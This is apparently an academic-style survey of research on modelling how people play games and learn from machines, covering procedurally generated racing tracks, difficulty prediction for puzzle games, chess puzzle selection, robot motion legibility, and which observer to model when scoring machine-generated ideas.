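*Towards automatic personalised content creation for racing games* (Togelius, De Nardi and Lucas, 2007) describes an early system that modelled five people and then generated tracks to suit them. Each person drove a simulated toy car around a test track with 30 waypoints. At each waypoint, the game recorded the car's speed and how far it was to the left or right.

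The researchers first trained models to copy what the driver did in each situation, but these models rarely finished a lap. A small error would take the car into a situation the data didn't cover, and since nobody had crashed during the recording, the models had no examples of how to recover.

They then took a neural network that could already drive safely on many tracks and evolved it to resemble each person. Each generation had 100 networks. The program kept the 50 whose total progress was closest to the person's, then the 30 of those that best matched the person's speeds, and then the 20 of those that best matched the person's position on the track. Four mutated copies of each survivor replaced the other 80. After 50 generations, the models closely matched the drivers' progress, which ranged from 1.31 to 2.59 laps in 1,500 time steps. The models also picked up some of the drivers' habits.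 For example, one model crashed into the wall at the first sharp turn, as the person it was based on had done.

The same kind of selection then evolved the tracks. It first favoured tracks on which the model passed about 30 waypoints in 700 time steps, then those on which its progress varied most over five runs, and then those that allowed a high top speed. At their pace on the test track, the slowest driver would pass about 18 waypoints in 700 steps and the fastest would pass 36. So if the waypoints are similarly spaced, a target of 30 requires an easier track than the test track for the slowest driver and a harder one for the fastest. The track evolved for one fairly careful driver had no sharp turns.

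Togelius and colleagues also discuss the game designer Raph Koster's idea that fun comes from learning. On this view, a good track would be hard at first but quick to master. They could not test this with their models because the networks stayed fixed while driving, so progress varied between runs only because of random noise. They also report no test of the evolved tracks on the people they were meant for.

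### Imitating Candy Crush players

Candy Crush Saga has thousands of levels in which players swap candies to make matches. In *Crushing Candy Crush* (2017), Erik Poromaa tried to predict people's average success rate with a bot that used tree search. *Simulating Human Game Play for Level Difficulty Estimation with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) instead describes a network trained on real players' moves. Gudmundsson, Eisen and colleagues took the same approach in *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning* (2018).

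King's slides from Asadi (2019) describe an agent whose network gives a probability to each of 144 possible moves. The agent plays all the levels, and King compares its success rate with that of players. A regression can then use the agent's success rate on a new level to predict how people will do on it. This step is necessary because some game elements are easier for a network than for a person, and others are harder.

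One agent can't represent every kind of player. In *Improving Automatic Playtesting through Gameplay Simulation with Player Modeling Techniques*, Anghileri (2018) sorted players into six groups by how their success varied across levels, and trained an agent for each group. On new levels, this reduced the mean absolute error of the predicted success rates by 13% compared with a single agent.

Imitation is least reliable for new game elements because there are no player moves to imitate yet. Fragkedaki, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of GAT and BERT for Human-Like Playtesting*, replaced King's grid-based networks with two designs that represent how the pieces on a board relate to each other, and these performed better on challenging boards. They evaluated models by how often they pick the player's move and how closely their success rates follow those of players.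 Both measures are useful because search made ALLIE a much stronger chess player while barely changing its move-matching accuracy.

### Predicting who passes and who quits

Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, used agents that learned by trial and error rather than imitation. They had data from 95,266 players on 168 levels of Angry Birds Dream Blast, a mobile puzzle game. They trained a separate agent on each level, which took about 60 hours. A regression used 16 statistics of the agent's play to predict the level's pass rate and its *churn*, the share of players who tried the level and then stopped playing for at least a week.

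They defined the pass rate as the average of one divided by each player's number of attempts. This is higher than the chance of passing on a single attempt. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and everyone keeps trying until they pass, the pass rate is 0.61.

They also simulated a population of 2,000 players who differed in skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. Suppose a level has a difficulty of 0.60 and a simulated player starts it with a skill of 0.50, which rises by 0.04 after each failure. The player fails at 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 and passes on the fourth attempt at 0.62. A less persistent player with the same skill might quit after the third failure. Players who pass may still quit from boredom, and those who remain go on to the next level.

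| Average error | Pass rate | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 11.2 percentage points | 0.87 percentage points |
| With the simulated population | 11.5 percentage points | 0.61 percentage points |

The simulated population improved the predictions of churn but not of pass rates. When Roohi and colleagues gave it the real pass rates instead of the agents' estimates, the squared error for churn fell by 71%, so most of the remaining churn error came from misjudging difficulty.

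The model also simulates learning by raising a player's skill after each failure. Removing this gain increased the squared error for pass rates from 0.023 to 0.032. The gain disappears when the player reaches the next level, so the model represents people getting used to a level but not learning anything they can use later. Average skill still rises slightly over the game because less skilled players quit sooner.

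Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) added tree search to the agent in a later paper, *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*. On the five hardest levels, the original agent had passed at most 0.6% of its runs, and with search it passed between 15% and 60%. Search and a better choice of statistics together lowered the squared error for pass rates from 0.0195 to 0.0142, or from a typical error of 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers seem to have chosen the statistics using human data from all 168 levels, including those they later used for testing, so the true improvement may be a little smaller.

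### Why an agent's best runs can predict better

*Estimating Player Completion Rate in Mobile Puzzle Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli, 2023) compared agents with about 900,000 players of another puzzle game, Lily's Garden. The best predictor of how often people completed a level was the number of moves an agent needed in roughly its best 5% of runs.

The likely reason is that people run out of moves, whereas the agent could continue far beyond the limit. For example, two levels might each have a limit of 30 moves. On level A, half of the agent's runs take 20 moves and the other half get stuck and take 80, for an average of 50. On level B, every run takes 40. Level A looks harder on average, but people who played like the agent would pass A half the time and never pass B. Ranking the levels by the agent's best run, 20 moves on A and 40 on B, gives the right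 order.

The agent's pass rate within the limit would also order these two levels correctly. Roohi and colleagues found that the pass rate worked best when they averaged it over all runs. On very hard levels, however, the agent hardly ever passes, so its pass rate can't distinguish between those levels. The share of goals it clears can still vary, and that share predicted human pass rates best when the researchers calculated it from only the top 5% of runs.

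A more skilled agent doesn't necessarily predict difficulty for people better. In Lily's Garden, the best-playing agent had trained on 100 levels and then on the level being tested, but its results correlated less with people's results than a random agent's did. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that it had memorized some levels while still learning others. Among the trained agents, the least skilled one's results correlated best with people's.

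### New levels and language-model players

Predictions are most useful before anyone has played a level. *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games* (Kristensen and Burelli, 2024) tested how well models could predict the average number of attempts on 99 levels they had not seen. In general, only models that used data from an automated player did better than guessing 3.23 attempts for every level. Even these tended to overestimate the difficulty of easy levels and underestimate that of hard ones, so a generator that relied on them would produce levels more extreme in difficulty than intended.

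Predictions for individuals were much less accurate, with a typical error of about 3.8 attempts even on levels other people had already played. Much of that error is unavoidable, because if every attempt has the same chance of success and the average is 3.23 attempts, luck alone produces a typical error of about 2.7.

Language models can play a new game without training on it. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (2024) found that they played worse than the average person, but that their performance correlated strongly with difficulty for people. The gap between models and people depends on the type of game. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 84% of card-game levels within ten tries, compared with 96% for people. In platform games, which require precisely timed jumps, it passed 64% and people passed 87%. A score based on such an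 agent would exaggerate the difficulty of timing. *Simulating Strategy and Dexterity for Puzzle Games* (Isaksen, Wallace and colleagues, 2017) models the choice of a move separately from its execution, so that difficulty in timing isn't mixed with difficulty in strategy.

### Choosing chess puzzles from past attempts

Chess websites generate puzzles automatically from people's games and must match them to players. Chess.com gives both players and puzzles a rating and picks at random from the puzzles within 200 points of the player's rating. Each failure lowers this range by 100 points, until after four failures it runs from 600 to 200 points below the player's rating.

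Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a better rule using 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million players. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns which choices lead to high rewards from past records, without trying its own choices on anyone. The reward for a puzzle was

$$r = \frac{c}{N}\, e^{0.002\,(R_{\text{puzzle}}-R_{\text{player}})},$$

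where $c$ is the number of correct moves out of $N$ and each $R$ is a rating. Solving a puzzle at one's own level earns 1, solving one rated 200 points higher earns 1.49, and getting half the moves right at one's own level earns 0.5.

They estimated how the learned rule would perform by reweighting past attempts. If the learned rule was five times as likely as Chess.com's to choose a puzzle, the reward from that puzzle counted five times. They limited these weights to between 0.1 and 10 and evaluated sequences of 32 puzzles.

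| Player's puzzle rating | Total reward, Chess.com's rule | Total reward, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

Only the gains for players rated below 1000 are statistically significant, and the largest, 57.4, looks too high. Chess.com never serves a puzzle rated more than 200 points above the player, so players in these records could gain at most about 48 from 32 puzzles. If the totals are sums over the 32 puzzles, as the description suggests, a gain of 57.4 is impossible and the estimate probably comes from the reweighting.

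The reward also doesn't measure learning. It is high when people solve puzzles rated above their level, which may just mean that the ratings are wrong. It is zero for a puzzle that a player gets completely wrong, even if seeing the solution teaches the player something. And when a player improves, their rating rises, which lowers the reward for solving the same puzzle and largely cancels out the effect of learning on the reward.

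Nie and colleagues also had language models imitate eight chess experts and rate the puzzles. The models rated the learned rule's puzzles as more fun, at 70 out of 100 compared with 66, but equally informative. Nobody has yet tested the rule on players, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs direct human evaluation.

### Two levels with the same pass rate

Suppose a game has two levels, a luck level and a trick level, and 40% of attempts at each succeed. The luck level depends on which pieces fall, so every attempt has a 40% chance of success, whoever is playing. The trick level depends on knowing how to clear a certain obstacle. Of the players who reach this level, 40% already know the trick and always pass. The others fail until they learn it, and after each failure, 40% of those still stuck learn it.

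| | Luck level | Trick level |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the first attempt | 40% | 40% |
| Pass on the next attempt after a failure | 40% | 40% |
| Average attempts needed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pass when replaying the level | 40% | 100% |
| Pass a new level of the same kind, without playing this one | 40% | 40% |
| Pass a new level of the same kind, after passing this one | 40% | 100% |

The two levels have identical values in the top three rows, which cover the data studios normally use to measure difficulty. Item response theory would also give them the same difficulty if it used only first attempts by the same players. But players learn nothing from the luck level, while playing the trick level raises their success on new levels by 60 percentage points.

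Replays would reveal a difference, but a player might pass a replay by memorizing the board. A new level that requires the same trick would give the best evidence. A studio could randomly choose half its players to skip the original level, then compare how both halves do on their first attempt at the new one. It would also need to count the players who quit, because otherwise the group that played the original level would look better just because its less persistent members had left.

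A simulated player can do part of this without people. Anghileri measured how an agent's success rate changed as it played more strategically. The rate stays flat on a level that depends on luck and rises on one that requires strategy. In Candy Crush, level 154 required much more strategy than level 155. This test would separate the luck level from the trick level, but it can't distinguish a trick that people learn in five minutes from one that takes them months.

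Chess.com's records contain something close to the randomized experiment. The site picks puzzles at random within a range, so chance decides which of two players with the same rating and recent results gets a particular puzzle. Researchers could compare how those players do on later puzzles with the same motif, such as an exchange sacrifice. The average puzzle has about 3,500 recorded attempts. With one later test per attempt and success rates near 50%, a puzzle would have to raise later success by about 2.4 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Most single puzzles probably have a smaller effect. Combining puzzles that share a motif would make smaller effects detectable, although 26% of the puzzles have no motif label.

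## Modelling what an onlooker infers from a robot's movement

Game players learn by trying a level, but people can also learn about a machine by watching it. The most explicit models of what an onlooker infers come from robotics, where people need to predict what a robot will do. Someone clearing a table with a robot has to guess which object its hand is moving toward early enough to avoid reaching for the same one.

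*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to assume go together. *Legibility* is how quickly and confidently an onlooker can infer a robot's goal from partial behaviour. *Predictability* is how closely the behaviour matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal expects.

The terms "predictable" and "legible" come from handwriting. People expect a private diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, which is predictable but may be hard to read. Legible writing takes effort and looks less like the owner's usual hand. A robot's movement can involve the same conflict. If two bottles stand close together, a robot that reaches straight for the right-hand one moves as expected, but for much of the way it could be heading for either. Swinging wide to the right makes the goal clear sooner, but an onlooker who knew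 the goal wouldn't expect it.

### Bayesian goal inference

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) quantifies both properties. Its model assumes that an onlooker expects the robot to move efficiently, as measured by a cost function $C$ such as path length. The probability that the onlooker assigns to a path falls exponentially as its cost rises.

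By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal $G$ is proportional to its prior probability $P(G)$ times the chance that a robot with that goal would have moved as it did. That chance is the share of all routes to the goal that begin with the observed movement, where cheaper routes count for more. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each set of routes by its cheapest member, which gives

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; P(G)\, e^{-\left[C_{\text{so far}} + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\right]}.$$

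Here $S$ is the starting point, $Q$ is where the hand is now, and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from a given point. The bracketed expression is the size of the detour if $G$ is the goal.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and reaching either from the start has a cost of 10. The robot is heading for A, and the onlooker has seen part of its movement.

| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
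|---|---|---|
| Total cost if the goal is A | 10 | 11 |
| Total cost if the goal is B | 12 | 15 |
| Detour if the goal is A | 0 | 1 |
| Detour if the goal is B | 2 | 5 |
| Probability of A | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| How expected the path is, given A (direct path = 1) | 1 | 0.37 |

For the direct path, goals A and B get weights of $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, so the probability of A is 1/1.14, or 0.88. The exaggerated path has a cost one unit higher, which makes it 37% as likely as the direct path if the goal is A, but it would be a very poor way to reach B.

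The movement so far adds the same amount to the total for each goal, so it cancels out. The modelled onlooker therefore considers only where the hand is now, not how it got there. If the robot first went in a circle, adding 30 units, the totals for the exaggerated path would be 41 and 45, and the probability of A would still be 0.98. A real onlooker, however, might wonder whether the robot was broken.

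The legibility score is the average probability an onlooker gives the true goal over the movement, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. Suppose the true goal is A, and an onlooker gives it probabilities of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88 at three points along the direct path, and 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98 along the exaggerated one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 0.66 and 0.84. A planning program can start from the most efficient path and make small changes that raise the score. However, Dragan and Srinivasa found in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) that exaggeration beyond a certain limit made people less confident about the goal.

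### Tests with people

To check that legibility and predictability conflict in practice, Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos to 432 people recruited online. In each video, a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two nearby objects. For each of the three, the model scored one path as more predictable and another as more legible.

Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched both paths and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference held for the point and the human but not for HERB. (The printed p-value for the human, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint.)

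Other participants saw one path and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they were given. The legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable path 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were in the direction the model predicted, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

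Watching a video is also easier than working next to a robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion in a physical task. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applied the idea to robots that guess where the person steering them wants to go and then help. Legible motion shows the person what the robot has guessed, so they can stop steering earlier when the guess is right. This reduced users' effort by 27% in physical trials and 47% in simulation.

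### Examples that reveal an objective

An onlooker who can tell which bottle a robot is reaching for still doesn't know what it will do later. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends legibility from single movements to plans with many actions. A more ambitious aim is to help people anticipate a machine's whole *policy*, meaning what it does in every situation it might face.

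In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues tried this with a simulated self-driving car. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to other cars, acceleration and turning. An onlooker who grasped the weights, even without being able to state them, could predict how the car would drive on a new stretch of road. Inferring an objective from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

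A program selected from 21,216 traffic scenes those that would most raise the probability an onlooker gave to the true weights. An empty road is useless because cautious and aggressive cars drive the same way on it. A scene in which the car must merge in front of or behind another car is much more informative.

The choice of scenes depends on how precisely the onlooker reasons. Suppose that in some scene a cautious car would leave a gap of 20 metres, a moderate car 19 and an aggressive car 8. If the gap is 19 metres, an onlooker with perfect perception and calculation concludes that the car is moderate. A person who can't see a one-metre difference rules out only the aggressive car and needs another scene. The program did choose only one example for the perfect onlooker.

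Huang and colleagues compared this exact model with five approximate ones in a study with 191 participants. After watching the chosen examples, each participant saw six new scenes and picked the car's path from four options. The best approximate model assumed that people rule out an objective only if it would have produced a visibly different path. Its examples led to significantly better scores than the exact model's single example, but most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers chose the best model after seeing the results, so the comparison somewhat favours that model. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03), so it didn't explain the difference. The best model's examples did not significantly outperform eight examples from randomly chosen scenes.

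### People who imitate and people who infer goals

Someone can predict a machine by inferring its objective, or by finding the most similar example and assuming the machine will do the same thing again. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested whether the best examples to show depend on which method a person uses.

Lage and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a program chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients from six blood measurements, with the medical names disguised. In the other, a program moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour carried a reward or a penalty. For each task, they made one set of examples for a simulated learner that imitates and another for a simulated learner that infers rewards. They then gave each of 147 people one of the sets and asked for predictions in nine new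 situations.

| Task and intended learner | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, for imitators | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, for reward-inferrers | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, for imitators | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, for reward-inferrers | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the HIV task and 20% on the grid. The simulated learners did far better with examples made for them, and so did people on the HIV task. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% of people described imitation and only one described inferring what the treatments were for.

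On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference overall. About 27% of people described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Those who inferred rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who imitated. People chose their own way of reasoning, so some of that gap may reflect differences in skill at the task. Still, a single learner model for both tasks would have been wrong about most people on at least one of them.

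In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) collected more detailed evidence about how people reason by teaching 39 participants how two robots behave on small grids. One robot was a taxi that avoids mud if the detour is short enough, and the other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. Participants watched demonstrations, predicted the robot's path on new grids and saw the right answer when they were wrong. One group also explained its predictions, while another saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it.

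Of the 25 people in those two groups, 15 mostly explained themselves in terms of costs and rewards, and only two mostly imitated. The 15 also did better than most of the others on the final tests. Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as learners who infer rewards. But the lessons came from earlier research that had selected them for that kind of learner, so imitators may have done worse because the examples didn't suit them.

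The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about the teaching methods. Both groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the first test and a second test about a day later, while the control group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as better retention, but the differences were not statistically significant, and only 30 people took the second test.

### What counts as efficient

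All these models depend on people expecting efficient behaviour, and there is good evidence that even infants expect it. In experiments that the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) draws on, infants watched a shape go around an obstacle to reach its goal. When the obstacle was gone, they were surprised if the shape still took the long way round.

People may expect a robot to move efficiently but disagree about what counts as efficient. After the surprising result for HERB, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A third thought it would push against the other object for support. Each answer made sense given what that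 person believed about the robot, but no single cost function fits them all.

An onlooker may also not know what a robot can do. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) gives the example of a robot waiter that cannot pass between two tables. Customers expect it to take the gap, so its most efficient route looks like a detour, and the model would mispredict which booth they think it is serving.

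*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an onlooker who expects others to plan only a short way ahead, and who can therefore recognize the goal behind a failed attempt. In a pilot with eight people, this model's inferences were closer to the participants' than those of a model that assumed optimal planning. Researchers have usually written the observer model by hand, but *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning what onlookers expect from data.

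### Which goals the onlooker considers

The two-goal example works because the onlooker and the robot's designer have the same two goals in mind. In a hallway, the designer can easily pick goals that the onlooker doesn't have in mind. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot and rated each from 1 to 9.

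| What the robot's movement made clear | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of the hallway it was going to | 4.62 | 3.09 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| A passing side fixed at random | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| The passing side already emerging between them | 5.75 | 2.52 |

The robot that signalled its destination got the worst ratings, and people changed speed most abruptly around it. They could already see which way it was going, but they wanted to know which side it would pass on. Here the most legible path to the destination is also the most predictable one, straight down the hallway and often straight at the person.

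The two best robots also adapted to the person, which alone might explain their ratings. The fairest comparison is between the robot that signalled its destination and the one with a fixed side, since neither adapted. People moved more smoothly around the fixed-side robot but did not rate it significantly better. So choosing the right goals helped, but adapting to the person seems to have accounted for much of the improvement in ratings.

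Onlookers also think some goals are likelier than others from the start, whereas many models assume they consider all goals equally likely. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) showed people puzzles from Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and asked which of two places the player was aiming for. When only one of the goals was achievable, people chose it 61% of the time before the player had moved.

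### Whether people weigh evidence as Bayes' rule says

Once people had seen some moves, a Bayesian model closely matched their judgements of a Sokoban player's goal, but it needed the player's thinking time as well as the moves. Zhang and colleagues found that people used thinking time too, mainly when the moves were uninformative. When solving the puzzles themselves, people spent 2.8 seconds on a key step toward an easy goal and 7.8 seconds on one toward a hard goal, so a long pause is evidence that the player has the hard goal in mind.

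People may also pay too little attention to the evidence. Goyal and colleagues model this by dividing every cost by a number $\lambda$ that is larger for more distracted onlookers. In the two-goal example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.62 for the direct path and from 0.98 to 0.73 for the exaggerated one. Exaggeration still adds about 0.10, so it should help distracted people about as much as attentive ones. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion helped distracted pedestrians move smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve.

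The failure is clearer with the self-driving car. Huang and colleagues found that people who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind them, tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Someone reasoning about the car's objective would infer from one merge in front how the car balances speed against safety, and would still expect it to merge behind when the gap was too small.

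These people may have weighed the evidence correctly but considered different explanations, such as "this car always cuts in". In either case, a program that relied on the Bayesian model could choose examples that misled them. When the researchers added examples to cover every manoeuvre, those chosen using the best model finally outperformed randomly chosen scenes, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons).

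### Inferring a goal and acquiring a skill

In the two-goal example, the onlooker starts with a log loss of 1 bit about the robot's goal. The direct path reduces it to 0.18 bits and the exaggerated path to 0.03 bits. But if the next goal is again equally likely to be A or B, the loss returns to 1 bit. So although the movement was legible, the onlooker has learned nothing that helps with later artifacts, by Hughes and colleagues' definition.

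Repeated exposure leads to learning when something stays the same between movements. If the robot has reached for A nine times out of ten, an onlooker can start from a prior of 0.90. Seeing the direct reach then raises the probability of A to 0.985, which makes it as clear as the exaggerated reach. A car's objective also stays the same, so every example can improve predictions about the next.

An onlooker can even learn what counts as efficient movement for a particular robot. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) asked 25 people to pick, from three options, the movement they expected the robot HERB to make. After they watched HERB reach for a bottle in 13 positions, their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. A second, less natural style of movement stayed hard to predict even after more than twice as many examples. Familiarity also made some people too trusting, and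 they moved closer to the robot than was safe.

*Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) suggests that repetition isn't enough and that people also need contrasting examples of what a robot would not do. Narayan's wrong paths were examples of this kind and showed no significant benefit. However, that group had only 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

Better predictions don't always bring better performance, but they do in Narayan's taxi task, because predicting the robot's path means finding the best path oneself. Anyone who learns the penalty for driving through mud can find that path, since planning a route across a small grid is easy.

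In chess, the onlooker already knows the objective, and planning is the hard part. A club player who watches an engine make a quiet rook move would have to infer an intermediate goal, such as cutting off the enemy king. The Bayesian model can include such goals, but it assumes that the onlooker can judge how efficiently the move serves each one, which would require already understanding much of the strategy.

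## Choosing whose learning to model

A grandmaster might see the purpose of the same quiet rook move at once, so any score for the move depends on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues call the observer a free parameter of their definition and illustrate this with a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find every design new but learn nothing, while a student of aerospace engineering would find the designs new and learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand every design but might find none of them new.

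The definition works with any observer, so whoever builds a learner model has to decide how skilled the reference observer is, what they already know, how much they remember and how long they study. The observer could also be a group, or a person with a tool.

### How the ranking reverses

Suppose a machine has produced three chess ideas, and three players each study every idea for an hour. The table gives invented percentages of new positions each player solves before and after study.

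| Idea | Novice | Club player | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-move fork | 20 → 55 | 70 → 80 | 99 → 99 |
| Cutting off the king in a rook endgame | 5 → 10 | 30 → 60 | 95 → 96 |
| Quiet bishop move that provokes a weakness | 3 → 3 | 5 → 8 | 25 → 45 |

The novice gains nothing from the bishop idea, while the club player gains 3 percentage points and the grandmaster 20. The novice gains most from the fork, then the endgame, then the bishop idea, and the grandmaster's order is the reverse. The club player gains most from the endgame.

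Study time can also change the order. With fifty hours per idea, the club player might gain 15 points on the fork and 35 on the bishop move. Hughes and colleagues handle this with a *time horizon*, a limit on how long the observer watches. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve more and more tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA keeps gaining new abilities for about a month of training and then levels off, so an observer who watched for a week and one who watched for a year would disagree about whether it was open-ended.

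Prior knowledge matters even among players with the same rating. A 1500-rated player who has read endgame books might learn the rook idea in ten minutes, while another who has only played fast games might need a week. A test a month later could change the order again, because some ideas are easier to forget.

### Positions where stronger players do worse

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) tested whether a stronger chess player can do everything a weaker one can. It used positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play, and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on a free chess server and 880,000 by players in international tournaments.

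On average, blunders became steadily rarer as ratings rose. Some positions occurred thousands of times, so the researchers could also plot blunders against rating for individual positions. In several of the most common positions, rating made almost no difference. In several others, which they call *skill-anomalous*, stronger players blundered more often. In the examples they show, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so nobody had a reason to give up the win on purpose.

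Anderson and colleagues don't explain the anomaly. Stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that works in most similar endings but fails in this one. The amateur games in the study allowed each side only three minutes, which would encourage people to rely on such rules.

For a skill-anomalous position, the score $p_{1700} - p_{1500}$ is negative, so choosing lessons by this score would exclude the position. If the rule-of-thumb explanation is right, that would be a mistake, since a sentence about the exception might be enough to correct the error. The stronger players would also have the most to gain from the lesson.

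The position itself usually mattered more than the player. Let $\beta$ be the share of legal moves that are blunders. The average blunder rate roughly follows

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly players favour safe moves. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of 6% and 1%. When 90% are, it gives 38% and 8%, so a master in a dangerous position errs more than an amateur in a moderately safe one.

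Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders. Simple features of the position predicted them with 75% accuracy, and the two players' ratings with only 55%. When they held the position fixed, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Scoring one artifact for different observers resembles this fixed-position test, since the artifact stays the same and the person varies. Extra time on the clock also reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players.

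### Novices, experts and communities

The case for modelling a novice rests on three premises: an artifact is worth more if more people can use it, beginners far outnumber experts, and whatever a beginner can learn, other people can also learn or already know. If all three hold, a high score for a novice guarantees that an idea is widely accessible.

The first premise fails for something like a new surgical technique, which can help millions of patients even if only surgeons can learn it. The third is usually true, apart from cases like the skill-anomalous positions, but it creates a problem. People have probably already discovered most ideas that a beginner can learn in an hour, so a generator steered by a novice model will tend to rediscover known ideas such as the fork.

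Known ideas can still be worth teaching. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes earlier research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Lower-rated players made most of the gains, and ratings at world-champion level stayed flat.

The argument for modeling an expert is that a machine's newest ideas build on knowledge only experts have, that other people could not acquire this knowledge in any reasonable study time, and that an idea can be valuable even if very few people learn it. Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero's concepts on world-class grandmasters because a club player's failure would have been little evidence of whether anyone could learn them.

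Experts may also have habits that interfere with learning. A review, *Computers and chess masters*, reports that when a free superhuman Go engine appeared in 2017, younger players improved considerably more than older ones, although they may have used it more. Experts are also scarce, so there is little data for modelling them. If only a few people can follow what a machine does, everyone else has to trust their account of it.

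A community model assumes that members can learn different things, pass on what they learn or act on it for others, and tell whom to trust. Hughes and colleagues point out that human technology already depends on this, because it survives in a collective memory that no individual could hold. In Brinkmann and colleagues' transmission experiment, a strategy could survive even though many people never learned it, because learners saw who scored well.

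The premise about trust is the most likely to fail. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes a response in one opening that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the century's strongest players, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may have been right, but professionals seem to have given his reputation more weight than the move's results.

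A community model also has to represent how many people there are and who learns from whom. High-level opponents usually review their game together, so Beheim used records of who played whom to map how knowledge could spread. Opening variety was greatest when the population of players was intermediate in size, and its recent decline came as many small groups gave way to a few large ones.

### The augmented human

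An *augmented human* is a person working with a machine tool. This may be the most realistic observer for many tasks, but its learning is easy to mismeasure. Suppose a club player gives an engine's move a probability of 0.10 before study, without the engine, and 0.99 after study, with the engine open on the screen. The loss falls by 3.3 bits, but the player may only have read the answer. A random machine would score just as well if the screen showed its next move. If the engine were open both times, the gain would be zero.

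The tests before and after must therefore allow the same tools, and a separate test without tools must measure what the person has learned. Several recent experiments did both.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played the board game Othello with an AI assistant and 100 played without one, then both groups played unassisted. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed GPT-5 for the last three problems. Yao summarizes a 2025 trial in high-school mathematics that compared an ordinary chatbot with a tutor that gave hints.

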